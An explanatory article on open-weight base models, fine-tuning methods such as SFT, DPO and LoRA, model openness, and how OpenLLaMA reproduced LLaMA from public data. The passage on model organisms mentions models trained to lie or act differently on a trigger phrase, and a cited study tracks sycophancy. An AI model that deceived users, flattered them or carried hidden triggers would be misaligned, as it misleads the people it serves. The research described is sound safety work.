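# Open-weight base models in fine-tuning research: OpenLLaMA, its successors and their use in safety experiments

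## Base models, open weights and fine-tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Companies and research institutes make chat assistants by training base models further, and many of them publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Much AI safety research depends on these published weights. Researchers take a published model, train it a little more on data they choose (fine-tuning), and measure what changed, such as whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or whether behavior it learned in one narrow task appears elsewhere.

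Fine-tuning open-weight base models for research became more common from 2023, when Meta gave researchers its LLaMA models and an outside group reproduced them using public data, calling the result OpenLLaMA. Researchers can now choose from hundreds of models, while governments and developers disagree about whether the strongest ones should be downloadable. The choice of model matters scientifically because models differ in what they learned before the experiment and in how much their developers disclose about that training.

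### Pretraining and what follows it

Pretraining produces the base model. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then makes small changes to the model's weights (also called parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over the whole collection. Even small models are trained on a lot of text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of its OLMo 2 model on 4 trillion tokens. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) breaks this data down into web pages, academic papers, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles and code.

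A base model continues text. If the prompt is "What is the capital of Peru?", it may give the answer or write four more quiz questions, because questions on the web often appear in lists. It also has little tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer requests and decline some of them. On a 100-point scale, the base model scored 17.5 points lower at resisting harmful prompts and 34.5 points lower at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks.

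Developers close that gap with several further stages, which together go by the name of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ITERALIGN*, give the quantity that this training minimises:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, yᵢ for the token at position i in the training text, and x₀ to xᵢ₋₁ for the tokens before it. If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.33. Pretraining uses the same formula, so fine-tuning differs mainly in its data and, to a lesser extent, in which tokens count toward the loss. The fine-tuning recipe in Ai2's model card *OLMo 2 0425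 1B* takes a second file, a "label mask", which lets the training program skip the user's prompt and compute the loss on the answer alone.

SFT requires people to write good answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only requires them to choose between answers. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The method is expensive. Chen and colleagues note that Meta used more than a million human annotations to make Llama-2-chat with SFT and RLHF.

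Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford proposed in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Many academic projects use DPO because it replaces reinforcement learning with something close to ordinary supervised training. Some developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, without human judgement.

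These steps produce the instruction-tuned model. For most commercial models, the public sees only this final version, or the final version and the base. Ai2 also publishes the intermediate versions. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct versions of OLMo 2 7B as four separate downloads.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Papers and websites use "base model" in two senses, and the difference can change the meaning of a result. Strictly, the term means a model that has had only pretraining, but it is also used loosely for whatever model an experiment starts from. Chen and colleagues use the loose sense, defining a base model by its initial parameters, whether or not it has already had alignment training. Their "base LLMs" include Llama-2-chat, which was trained using a million annotations, and Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 user-shared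 conversations.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, uses "base model" in the loose sense, as a tag that records a model's parent, whatever training the parent has had. The parent listed on the card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* is a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT, DPO and a round of RLVR. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry avoids the confusion by listing a "base model" and an "end model" separately.

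"Starting checkpoint" is a better name for the loose sense of "base model". A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and the starting checkpoint is the copy an experiment begins from, whether or not the model can already chat and refuse requests.

The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models affects the average safety drop that Han and Takahashi report. They call Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the "base" and report that eight "fine-tunes" score on average 4.9 points lower on safety. One of the eight is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, from which the Instruct model was made. They state this openly, and included it to see whether their safety patch also worked on a model without instruction tuning. The average drop over the other seven is 3.1 points.

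A second, less obvious case is Aegis-SFT-DPO, which has the largest safety drop among the remaining seven models, 14 points. At the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, its weights differ from those of the instruction-tuned model by 18.3%, exactly as much as the pretrained model's do. Its maker therefore probably started from the pretrained model. If so, much of the deficit exists because the model never had the safety training, rather than because fine-tuning destroyed it.

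### LoRA and the cost of fine-tuning

The first obstacle to full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, is memory. Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. In a common set-up, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each of the two averages. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs 7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 GB, not counting memory for the text it is processing, which is more than an 80 GB processor can hold. Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 40 GB processors using DeepSpeed, a software library that can spread the load over several processors.

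Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, is much cheaper. It leaves each large weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The layer then computes with

W + BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.78% as many. LoRA adds the product BA, which is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, to W entry by entry. B normally starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like its starting checkpoint.

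The saving applies to the whole model. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of this size. LoRA on all 128 matrices trains about 16.8 million numbers, as many as one original matrix holds. These take 0.27 GB of memory at 16 bytes each, while the frozen weights take 14 GB at 2 bytes each. With short texts, the job fits on a single 24 GB graphics card. It produces an adapter, a file of about 34 MB that a colleague can attach to the same starting checkpoint or remove.

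Because BA has rank 16 at most, LoRA can change W in only a few directions, so a LoRA run may not produce the same model as full fine-tuning on the same data. When two studies' results conflict and only one used LoRA, that difference is among the first things to check.

### How open a model is

Researchers can fine-tune some closed models without having the weights. OpenAI, for example, has offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o as a service, in which the customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains a private copy on its own machines, and the customer sends prompts to that copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A fully open model includes both, and usually intermediate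 checkpoints from training.

| | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Open weights | Full openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) | No; the customer sees outputs only | Yes, at every layer | Yes, and at earlier points in training too |
| Repeating the run years later | Only while the company keeps both the model and the service | Yes for the fine-tuning, if someone has kept the same weights | Yes for the fine-tuning, and for pretraining if someone can pay for it |
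| Searching the training data | No | No, unless the developer publishes it | Yes |
| Changing pretraining | No | No; researchers can only add training at the end | Yes, from the beginning or from an intermediate checkpoint |

For safety research, the largest step is from the first column to the second. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often needs direct access to the parameters and activations, and Tse and colleagues note that a company's programming interface does not provide them. Having the weights also makes it practical to repeat experiments. *Answering in the User's Variety* records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each downloaded checkpoint, so anyone who repeats the work can confirm that the files are the same, which customers of a fine-tuning service cannot do.

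Tse and colleagues, who generally favour openness, concede that weights alone do not let anyone reproduce a model's training from end to end. The same limitation applies to later models built on those weights. Ai2 published its training pipeline for DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes research answers, but built it on another developer's open-weight model whose pretraining data is not fully available. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on an effort to build a fully open search model, does not count DR Tulu as fully open for that reason.

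A model may solve a test because the questions were in its training text, and with a fully open model researchers can search the data to check. *OLMo-Detect* is a benchmark for methods that guess whether a given document was in the training data, and it uses OLMo 2's published corpus to score the guesses. Ai2 says its open releases have helped outsiders find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text in its models. Ai2 has an interest in saying so. Finding unintended behaviours requires little more than the weights, but reuse of human-written text is very hard to establish without the training data.

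### The range of models in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* names Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GLM-5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as open-weight families, and cites a French catalogue from November 2026 in which 310 of 648 language models have open weights. Alibaba released Qwen3 and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use. Google released Gemma 3 under its own terms, which list prohibited uses, and Meta released its Llama 3 models under its own community licence.

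A permissive licence does not make a model fully open. According to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, the French company OVHcloud released its 7-billion-parameter Olala mini under Apache 2.0 in the autumn of 2026 with weights, technical specifications and regulatory paperwork. The article does not list training data among the released materials. Even the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI does not require developers to publish their data set, as Clubic explains. It requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model could therefore meet that definition and still fail the criterion in the third row of the table.

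The best-known early suite of fully open models is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI published in 2023. It includes models of many sizes that share one training recipe, with checkpoints from throughout training, and researchers have used it heavily to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities. But even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, scores at about chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so the suite is unsuitable for experiments that need a competent model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares about 20 checkpoints from each of several Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models, but excludes Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly.

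Ai2's models have largely taken over Pythia's role. With *Olmo 3*, in November 2025, Ai2 released what it calls the whole "model flow", from the training data to the finished model. The base models have 7 and 32 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and Ai2 designed them for continued pretraining and fine-tuning. *Introducing Olmicro* describes Ai2's newest release, from 30 November 2026, which is a direct successor to Pythia. The release has five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The largest roughly matches the open model SmolLM3 3B on Ai2's benchmark suite after training on fewer than half as many tokens. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test ideas on small models first.

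Olmicro has two drawbacks for safety work. Four fifths of its layers are recurrent, so findings about its internals may not apply to models that use attention throughout, such as Llama 3. The release, under an Apache 2.0 licence, also contains only base models, so anyone who wants to study refusals in Olmicro will first have to train it to refuse. The PyTorchKR forum's summary *Olmicro* (2026) notes that Ai2 reports post-training results but that the release omits the post-trained models and the post-training code.

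Other developers have also released more than final weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an AMD model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token, and checkpoints released from every major stage of training. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM published K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with data, code and intermediate checkpoints, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Fully open models, once small and rather weak, are becoming larger and more capable, although most claims of competitive performance come from their developers. Few university groups could fine-tune a model with several hundred billion parameters, however.

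### Which small models people fine-tune

A model can be available without being widely used. On 7 January 2026, Han and Takahashi took a census of text-generation models on Hugging Face that had about 1 to 2 billion parameters and had been released since September 2024. For each model, they counted the fine-tuned models and, separately, the LoRA-type adapters that users had derived from it and published.

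| Starting checkpoint | Developer | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 845 | 617 | 1,680,138 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek | 608 | 173 | 1,369,667 |
| gemma-3-1b-pt | Google | 362 | 47 | 40,968 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Alibaba | 234 | 10 | 216,833 |
| LFM2-1.2B | Liquid AI | 55 | 7 | 378,103 |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | Microsoft | 11 | 8 | 481,434 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | Ai2 | 6 | 0 | 345,223 |

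The only fully open model in the table has the fewest fine-tunes, with six compared to Llama's 845. People download it more often than the Qwen base model and about eight times as often as the Gemma one, but they seldom publish anything built on it. DeepSeek made the model in the second row by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its larger R1, so it is not strictly a base model.

The table has one row per developer, so a second popular model from Alibaba or Meta would not appear, and the hub has no record of private experiments. Popularity among hobbyists and companies is also weak evidence of what safety researchers use. But it does affect which models' weaknesses spread furthest, since a flaw in Llama-3.2-1B can pass to more than a thousand published descendants.

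Those descendants are often poorly suited to research. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 models derived from the top four and kept the 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety. Using a language model to read the descriptions, they found that only 362 of these named the training data set and 147 mentioned any safety aim or measure. A researcher who finds odd behaviour in such a model often cannot trace it to a cause.

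### Why researchers start from a base model

The most obvious reason to fine-tune an existing model is that training one from scratch takes far more computing time. Ai2 trained Olmicro 2.7B in about a week on 16 machines, each with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. That is about 21,500 GPU-hours for a model that is tiny by commercial standards. Training ten variants for an experiment would take ten times as much. Fine-tuning an existing 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA can take a few hours on one GPU.

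Starting from a base model also lets the experimenter control the later training. Qwen's chat model reflects post-training on data that Alibaba has not published. Starting from the Qwen base model removes that unknown, although the pretraining data remains one. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines of post-training that Ai2 ran from the same OLMo 3 7B base. One aims at explicit reasoning, one at conversation, and one applies reinforcement learning without SFT beforehand. If the three behave differently, the cause must be in post-training, because they share all earlier training.

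Researchers can compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions to see what later training changed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) used this comparison to study when models acquire the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. It tested 13 checkpoints from five families, each with a base model and at least one model trained from it. Every checkpoint got the same multiple-choice questions in 81 versions, one with no suggested answer and two in each of 40 formats, where one version suggested the right answer and the other a wrong one. Testing only the finished chat models would have measured the habit but not shown which stage of training introduced it.

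A base model is not always a clean baseline for measuring the effects of fine-tuning. *Coopshift* (2026) compared 21 checkpoints from seven families and found that the fine-tuned version of SmolLM2 is listed as derived from a long-context variant, while the base model available for comparison is the ordinary published one. Part of any difference between the two may therefore come from the long-context training. Developers also now tend to finish pretraining with a stage of selected, higher-quality text, which can include instruction data. For OLMo 2, that stage included FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, so the model had seen many examples of instruction-following before its official instruction tuning began.

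A base model is the wrong starting point for some research questions. An experiment on how fine-tuning weakens refusals needs a model that already refuses, so it has to start from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and the researcher must accept the developer's post-training as given.

The comparison matters most for model organisms, which are models that safety researchers deliberately train to show a known unwanted or unusual behaviour, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease to study it. The model might lie about one topic, for example, or act differently when a certain phrase appears. Because researchers planted the behaviour, they know whether a detection method has found it, and they can run the same method on the starting checkpoint to check for false alarms. The usual objection is that a behaviour planted by a short fine-tuning run may be easier to find or remove than one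 that developed over months of ordinary training.

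## How OpenLLaMA reproduced LLaMA from public data

In early 2023, researchers had few strong base models to fine-tune. Models trained on public data, such as OPT and BLOOM, were available, but Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, judged none of them competitive with Google's PaLM-62B or DeepMind's Chinchilla, neither of which outsiders could download. Meta built LLaMA to fill this gap but restricted who could use it. Within four months, two Berkeley researchers had used public data and Meta's published description to train substitutes for the two smallest LLaMA models.

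### What Meta released

Meta announced four base models on 24 February 2023 and released no chat version.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Vector width | Training tokens | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 1.0 trillion | 0.0003 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 1.0 trillion | 0.0003 |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 billion | 60 | 6,656 | 1.4 trillion | 0.00015 |
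| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 1.4 trillion | 0.00015 |

These models were small for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind researchers had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens to make the best use of a fixed compute budget. Meta cared more about the cost of running the finished model, so it trained small models for longer, and Touvron and colleagues found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens. LLaMA 13B beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of its parameters, and it ran on a single GPU. This made it attractive to university groups.

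LLaMA's architecture is a standard transformer with three changes, all taken from earlier models. RMSNorm divides the vector entering each sub-layer by its root mean square, which stabilises training. SwiGLU, used in the feed-forward blocks, multiplies two projections of the input after applying a smooth function to one of them. Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating its vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are. Touvron and colleagues also published the optimiser settings, the learning-rate schedule and the batch size of 4 million tokens. Anyone with enough hardware could copy these choices, but the data was described in less detail, with only about a paragraph on each source.

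### The licence and the leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered access to the weights case by case, under a non-commercial licence, to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. About a week later, on 3 March, someone uploaded a torrent of the model to the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta got Hugging Face to take down copies a few days after that, but the torrent kept spreading. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* that the company said it would still continue its open research practices.

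The leak made the weights easy to get but gave nobody permission to use them. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* lets users create and distribute derivative works only for their own non-commercial research. The permission is personal, users cannot sublicense it, and Meta can end it at any time by giving notice. If a university group fine-tuned LLaMA to study how refusals fail and wanted to post the result, the fine-tuned model would presumably count as a derivative work. Anyone who downloaded it would need permission directly from Meta.

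Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) met this problem in March 2023 with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. In Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the group held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It later published a "weight diff", which Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page explains how to use. The idea is simple subtraction:

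published file = Alpaca's weights − LLaMA's weights

Anyone who has LLaMA can recover Alpaca by adding the weight differences Stanford released to LLaMA's weights. The file of differences is useless without LLaMA, and unlike a LoRA adapter it is as large as the model, about 13 GB at two bytes per number. Other researchers could therefore check Stanford's work only if Meta had approved their access to LLaMA or they were willing to use a leaked copy.

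### Rebuilding the data

In April 2023 the company Together, with several university groups and other partners, released RedPajama, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens built by following the recipe in Meta's paper. VentureBeat's *RedPajama replicates LLaMA to build open source, state-of-the-art LLMs* reported that the developers never had Meta's data. They collected the same seven kinds of text and adjusted their filters until the amount of each roughly matched Meta's.

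| Source | Share of LLaMA's training | LLaMA, billion tokens | RedPajama, billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 67% | 852 | 878 |
| C4 (web pages, filtered differently) | 15% | 190 | 175 |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 100 | 59 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 25 | 24 |
| Books | 4.5% | 25 | 26 |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 33 | 28 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2% | 27 | 20 |

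Meta's paper gives each source's share of the training tokens and how many times Meta trained on it, so readers can estimate how many tokens each source contained. For example, Common Crawl made up 67% of the 1.4 trillion training tokens and Meta trained on it 1.10 times, so it contained about 1.4 trillion × 0.67 ÷ 1.10 = 853 billion tokens.

The close totals are weak evidence that the texts are the same. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the gaps in Meta's description that the team had to fill. Meta used five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020 but did not name them. RedPajama used five from 2019 to 2023, so the two sets can share at most two. Meta also filtered web pages with a classifier trained to recognise the kind of pages Wikipedia cites, but did not describe it in detail. The RedPajama team trained its own classifier on 300,000 such pages and discarded pages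 scoring below 0.25, because that threshold left about as much text as Meta had.

RedPajama's other sources also differ from Meta's. Its Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023, while Meta's came from the summer of 2022. Its code filters removed files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, which left 41% less code than Meta had. The RedPajama team included Books3, a collection of e-books that Meta had also used, but later withdrew it over copyright. OpenLLaMA's first models were probably trained on the version with Books3, so someone who downloads RedPajama today cannot repeat even OpenLLaMA's training exactly.

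### Training the copies

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley AI Research trained OpenLLaMA under the name OpenLM Research. In early May 2023 they released a preview of a 7B model trained on only 200 billion tokens. They had released the 13B model by 19 June, according to The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023). The finished first series has models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets researchers fine-tune the models and post the results without asking permission.

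The model card, OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, gives the training speed of the 7B model as just over 2,200 tokens per second on each TPU-v4, a Google processor for machine learning. The total cost follows:

1,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 2,200 tokens per second ≈ 455 million chip-seconds ≈ 126,000 chip-hours

Training would take about three weeks on 256 chips. Google's TPU Research Cloud donated part of the computing time, and Stability AI provided computing time for the 13B model. Geng and Liu did not attempt the larger sizes. LLaMA 65B took about a million GPU-hours to train, based on the speed Touvron and colleagues report, 380 tokens per second on each Nvidia A100.

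OpenLLaMA differs from LLaMA in slightly more than its data set, although according to the card the preprocessing and hyperparameters are exactly the same. Nobody outside Meta could follow LLaMA's preprocessing exactly, because Meta had not fully described it. Geng and Liu also trained a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the two models split the same sentence slightly differently.

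The data mixture may also differ. Meta made more than two passes through Wikipedia and the books when training its larger models, which raised the two sources' combined share of training to 9%. They would make up only about 4% of a single pass through RedPajama. The model card does not list the proportions Geng and Liu used.

The model card describes OpenLLaMA's weights as a "drop in replacement" for LLaMA's. Programs written for LLaMA can load them because the layers have the same form. But the weight values come from a separate training run, so Alpaca's weight diff or a LoRA adapter made for LLaMA would not work on OpenLLaMA, and researchers had to repeat the fine-tuning.

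### How the scores compare

Geng and Liu tested their models and Meta's with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that runs the same benchmarks on any model. The averages in the final card cover 21 rows, several of which are different ways of scoring the same test.

| Model | Average | HellaSwag | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
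| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B v2 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, and the two ARC tests use school science questions. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The HellaSwag and ARC figures are length-normalised to correct for long answers being less probable simply because they contain more tokens.

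On average, the OpenLLaMA models score close to the original LLaMA models. At 7B, 15 of the 21 benchmark rows differ by two points or less, and only one differs by more than four. That row is normalised ARC-Easy, where LLaMA 7B scores 0.52 and OpenLLaMA 7B scores 0.68. Without normalisation the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so most of the difference comes from the scoring method. OpenLLaMA 7B leads by 0.4 points on average with this row included and trails by about 0.4 without it, but both differences are too small to mean much.

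The reported average for LLaMA 7B changed between editions of OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* card. An earlier edition gave it as 0.53, with OpenLLaMA 7B already at 0.55, so the reproduction seemed to have beaten the original by two points. Only two of LLaMA 7B's rows differ in the final card. The earlier edition listed 0.56 for "ddboolq" and 0.36 for HellaSwag, but the final card gives 0.56 for HellaSwag, so the labels had apparently been swapped and 0.36 was the BoolQ score. That score is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, and the final card replaces it with 0.75. This increase of 0.39 in one of 21 rows raises the average by 0.019, which accounts for the whole revision.

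Scores for the same LLaMA 7B weights also vary between teams:

| Task | Touvron and colleagues | OpenLM Research | Weber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 76.1 | 73 | 76.2 |
| BoolQ | 76.5 | 75 | 73.2 |
| WinoGrande | 70.1 | 68 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.6 | 41 | 41.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.2 | 41 | not reported |

A difference in scoring probably explains much of the 16-point gap on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. On most tasks Meta divided the log-probability of each answer by its length, but for OpenBookQA and BoolQ it used a ratio:

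P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | "Answer:")

If the model gives "ice" a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the bare word "Answer:", the ratio is 2. If it gives "condensation" 0.001 and 0.0001, the ratio is 10, so Meta's rule would select "condensation" even though "ice" is more probable after the question. The rule favours answers that the question makes more likely over answers that are common anyway. It does not explain the ARC-Challenge results, because Meta did not use it there and still reported about six points more than the other two teams. Geng and Liu attribute such differences to evaluation protocols in general.

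In Geng and Liu's tests, OpenLLaMA 7B scored one point below LLaMA 7B on HellaSwag. The gap is four points if the LLaMA score comes from Meta's paper instead. Only the first comparison is fair, because Geng and Liu ran the same program on both models.

Weber and colleagues trained RedPajama-INCITE 7B on RedPajama, and it scored 4.1 points below LLaMA 7B on HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite. They trained it on the Summit supercomputer, whose older GPUs do not support the number format that modern training relies on, so they had to use less than half of Meta's learning rate. They attribute the gap partly to this and partly to differences between RedPajama and Meta's data. OpenLLaMA used the same data with Meta's learning rate, yet OpenLLaMA 7B and RedPajama-INCITE 7B average within about a point of each other on the six tasks that both teams ran in EleutherAI's harness. This suggests that the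 learning rate was not the main problem, though the teams may have used different versions of the harness.

### Contamination and the tokenizer

Geng and Liu removed two tests, CB and WSC, from their comparison because their model did "suspiciously" well on them. CB tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a short text, and WSC tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to. Geng and Liu suspected contamination, meaning that the model's training data included test questions or answers. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score doesn't show how well it would do on new questions.

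The card does not report a search of the training data to confirm the suspicion. Dropping a test because the score looks too high also detects only the worst contamination. If a tenth of HellaSwag's questions were in RedPajama, and OpenLLaMA 7B had memorised all of them, its score would rise from 0.72 to about 0.75, which would not look suspicious. Other people can at least search RedPajama for the questions, which they cannot do with LLaMA's data. Contamination is a particular danger in fine-tuning experiments, because training that seems to teach a skill may only be drawing out memorised answers. Researchers later suspected that this had happened with Alibaba's Qwen models.

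The tokenizer can also cause problems. Hugging Face's software can automatically convert a model's tokenizer into a faster version, but OpenLLaMA's converted tokenizer sometimes splits text incorrectly. The model then receives token sequences unlike those it was trained on. The program doesn't crash, so a researcher may see only a lower score and blame the model. The model card tells users to turn off the fast version, including in the evaluation harness. A paper that reports poor results from OpenLLaMA without mentioning this setting deserves some suspicion.

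The second fault, which no setting can fix, is that the first series' tokenizer merges consecutive spaces into one before it splits the text. This does little harm to English prose but breaks Python code, which uses indentation to group lines. For example, the body of a loop might be indented by four spaces and the body of a condition inside it by eight. After merging, both are indented by one, and the program no longer runs. In June 2023, The Decoder reported the team's warning that the tokenizer was unsuitable for code. The first series is therefore a poor choice of base model for experiments that fine-tune on code.

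### The v2 models and Meta's later licences

In July 2023 Geng and Liu released second versions of the 7B and 3B models. The upload histories of OpenLM Research's *open_llama_7b_v2* (2023) and *open_llama_3b_v2* (2023) date them to 6 and 16 July respectively. Most of the web text now came from RefinedWeb, the data set used to train Abu Dhabi's Falcon models, instead of RedPajama. The code came from StarCoder, a collection made for training programming models. Only the Wikipedia, book, scientific and Stack Exchange text still came from RedPajama.

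The v2 models therefore share LLaMA's architecture and training settings but no longer follow its data recipe. They are also somewhat harder to reproduce because, as Weber and colleagues note, only part of RefinedWeb is public and its developers did not release the processing code. According to the card, v2 is slightly better than v1. The 7B average rises from 0.55 to 0.56, and the 3B average by about 0.3 points, too little to show after rounding. The 3B v2 gains three points on HellaSwag and loses three on RTE. Since the two versions had different training data, a study that names only "OpenLLaMA 3B" leaves its starting checkpoint unclear.

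On 18 July, two days after the upload of the 3B v2, Meta released Llama 2 under far looser terms that allowed many commercial uses, which removed much of the original reason for OpenLLaMA. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets users distribute fine-tuned versions if they include a copy of the agreement. Later licenses added conditions. The *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a model fine-tuned from Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. These conditions are tolerable for research, which helps explain why people have published so many fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B.

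The Llama line seems to have ended. Its last release was Llama 4, in April 2025, and a year later Meta replaced Llama in its chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark. Researchers can still use the old weights, though Meta has never released the training data.

### In what sense OpenLLaMA is a reproduction

The first OpenLLaMA series follows LLaMA's recipe and roughly matches its benchmark scores. This supports the main claim of Meta's paper, that public data is enough to train a competitive model, because a separate team got about the same result from its own collection of similar text. The evidence covers only the 7B and 13B sizes.

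For fine-tuning research, it matters more whether an experiment on OpenLLaMA would have given the same result on LLaMA. The benchmarks cannot settle this, so a researcher who wants to make a claim about LLaMA still has to run the experiment on LLaMA. The benchmarks measure how often a model picks the right answer, and two models with equal averages may still differ in what they have memorised or how readily they learn a new behaviour. Touvron and colleagues also tested LLaMA for bias and toxic output, but the OpenLLaMA card has no such tests apart from TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

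The comparison with LLaMA is weakest for the 3B model, since Meta never made a LLaMA of that size and Geng and Liu had to choose the dimensions themselves. Of the three OpenLLaMA models, it took the least compute to fine-tune, and alignment researchers soon used it as a starting checkpoint.

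## Two alignment experiments that started from OpenLLaMA-3B

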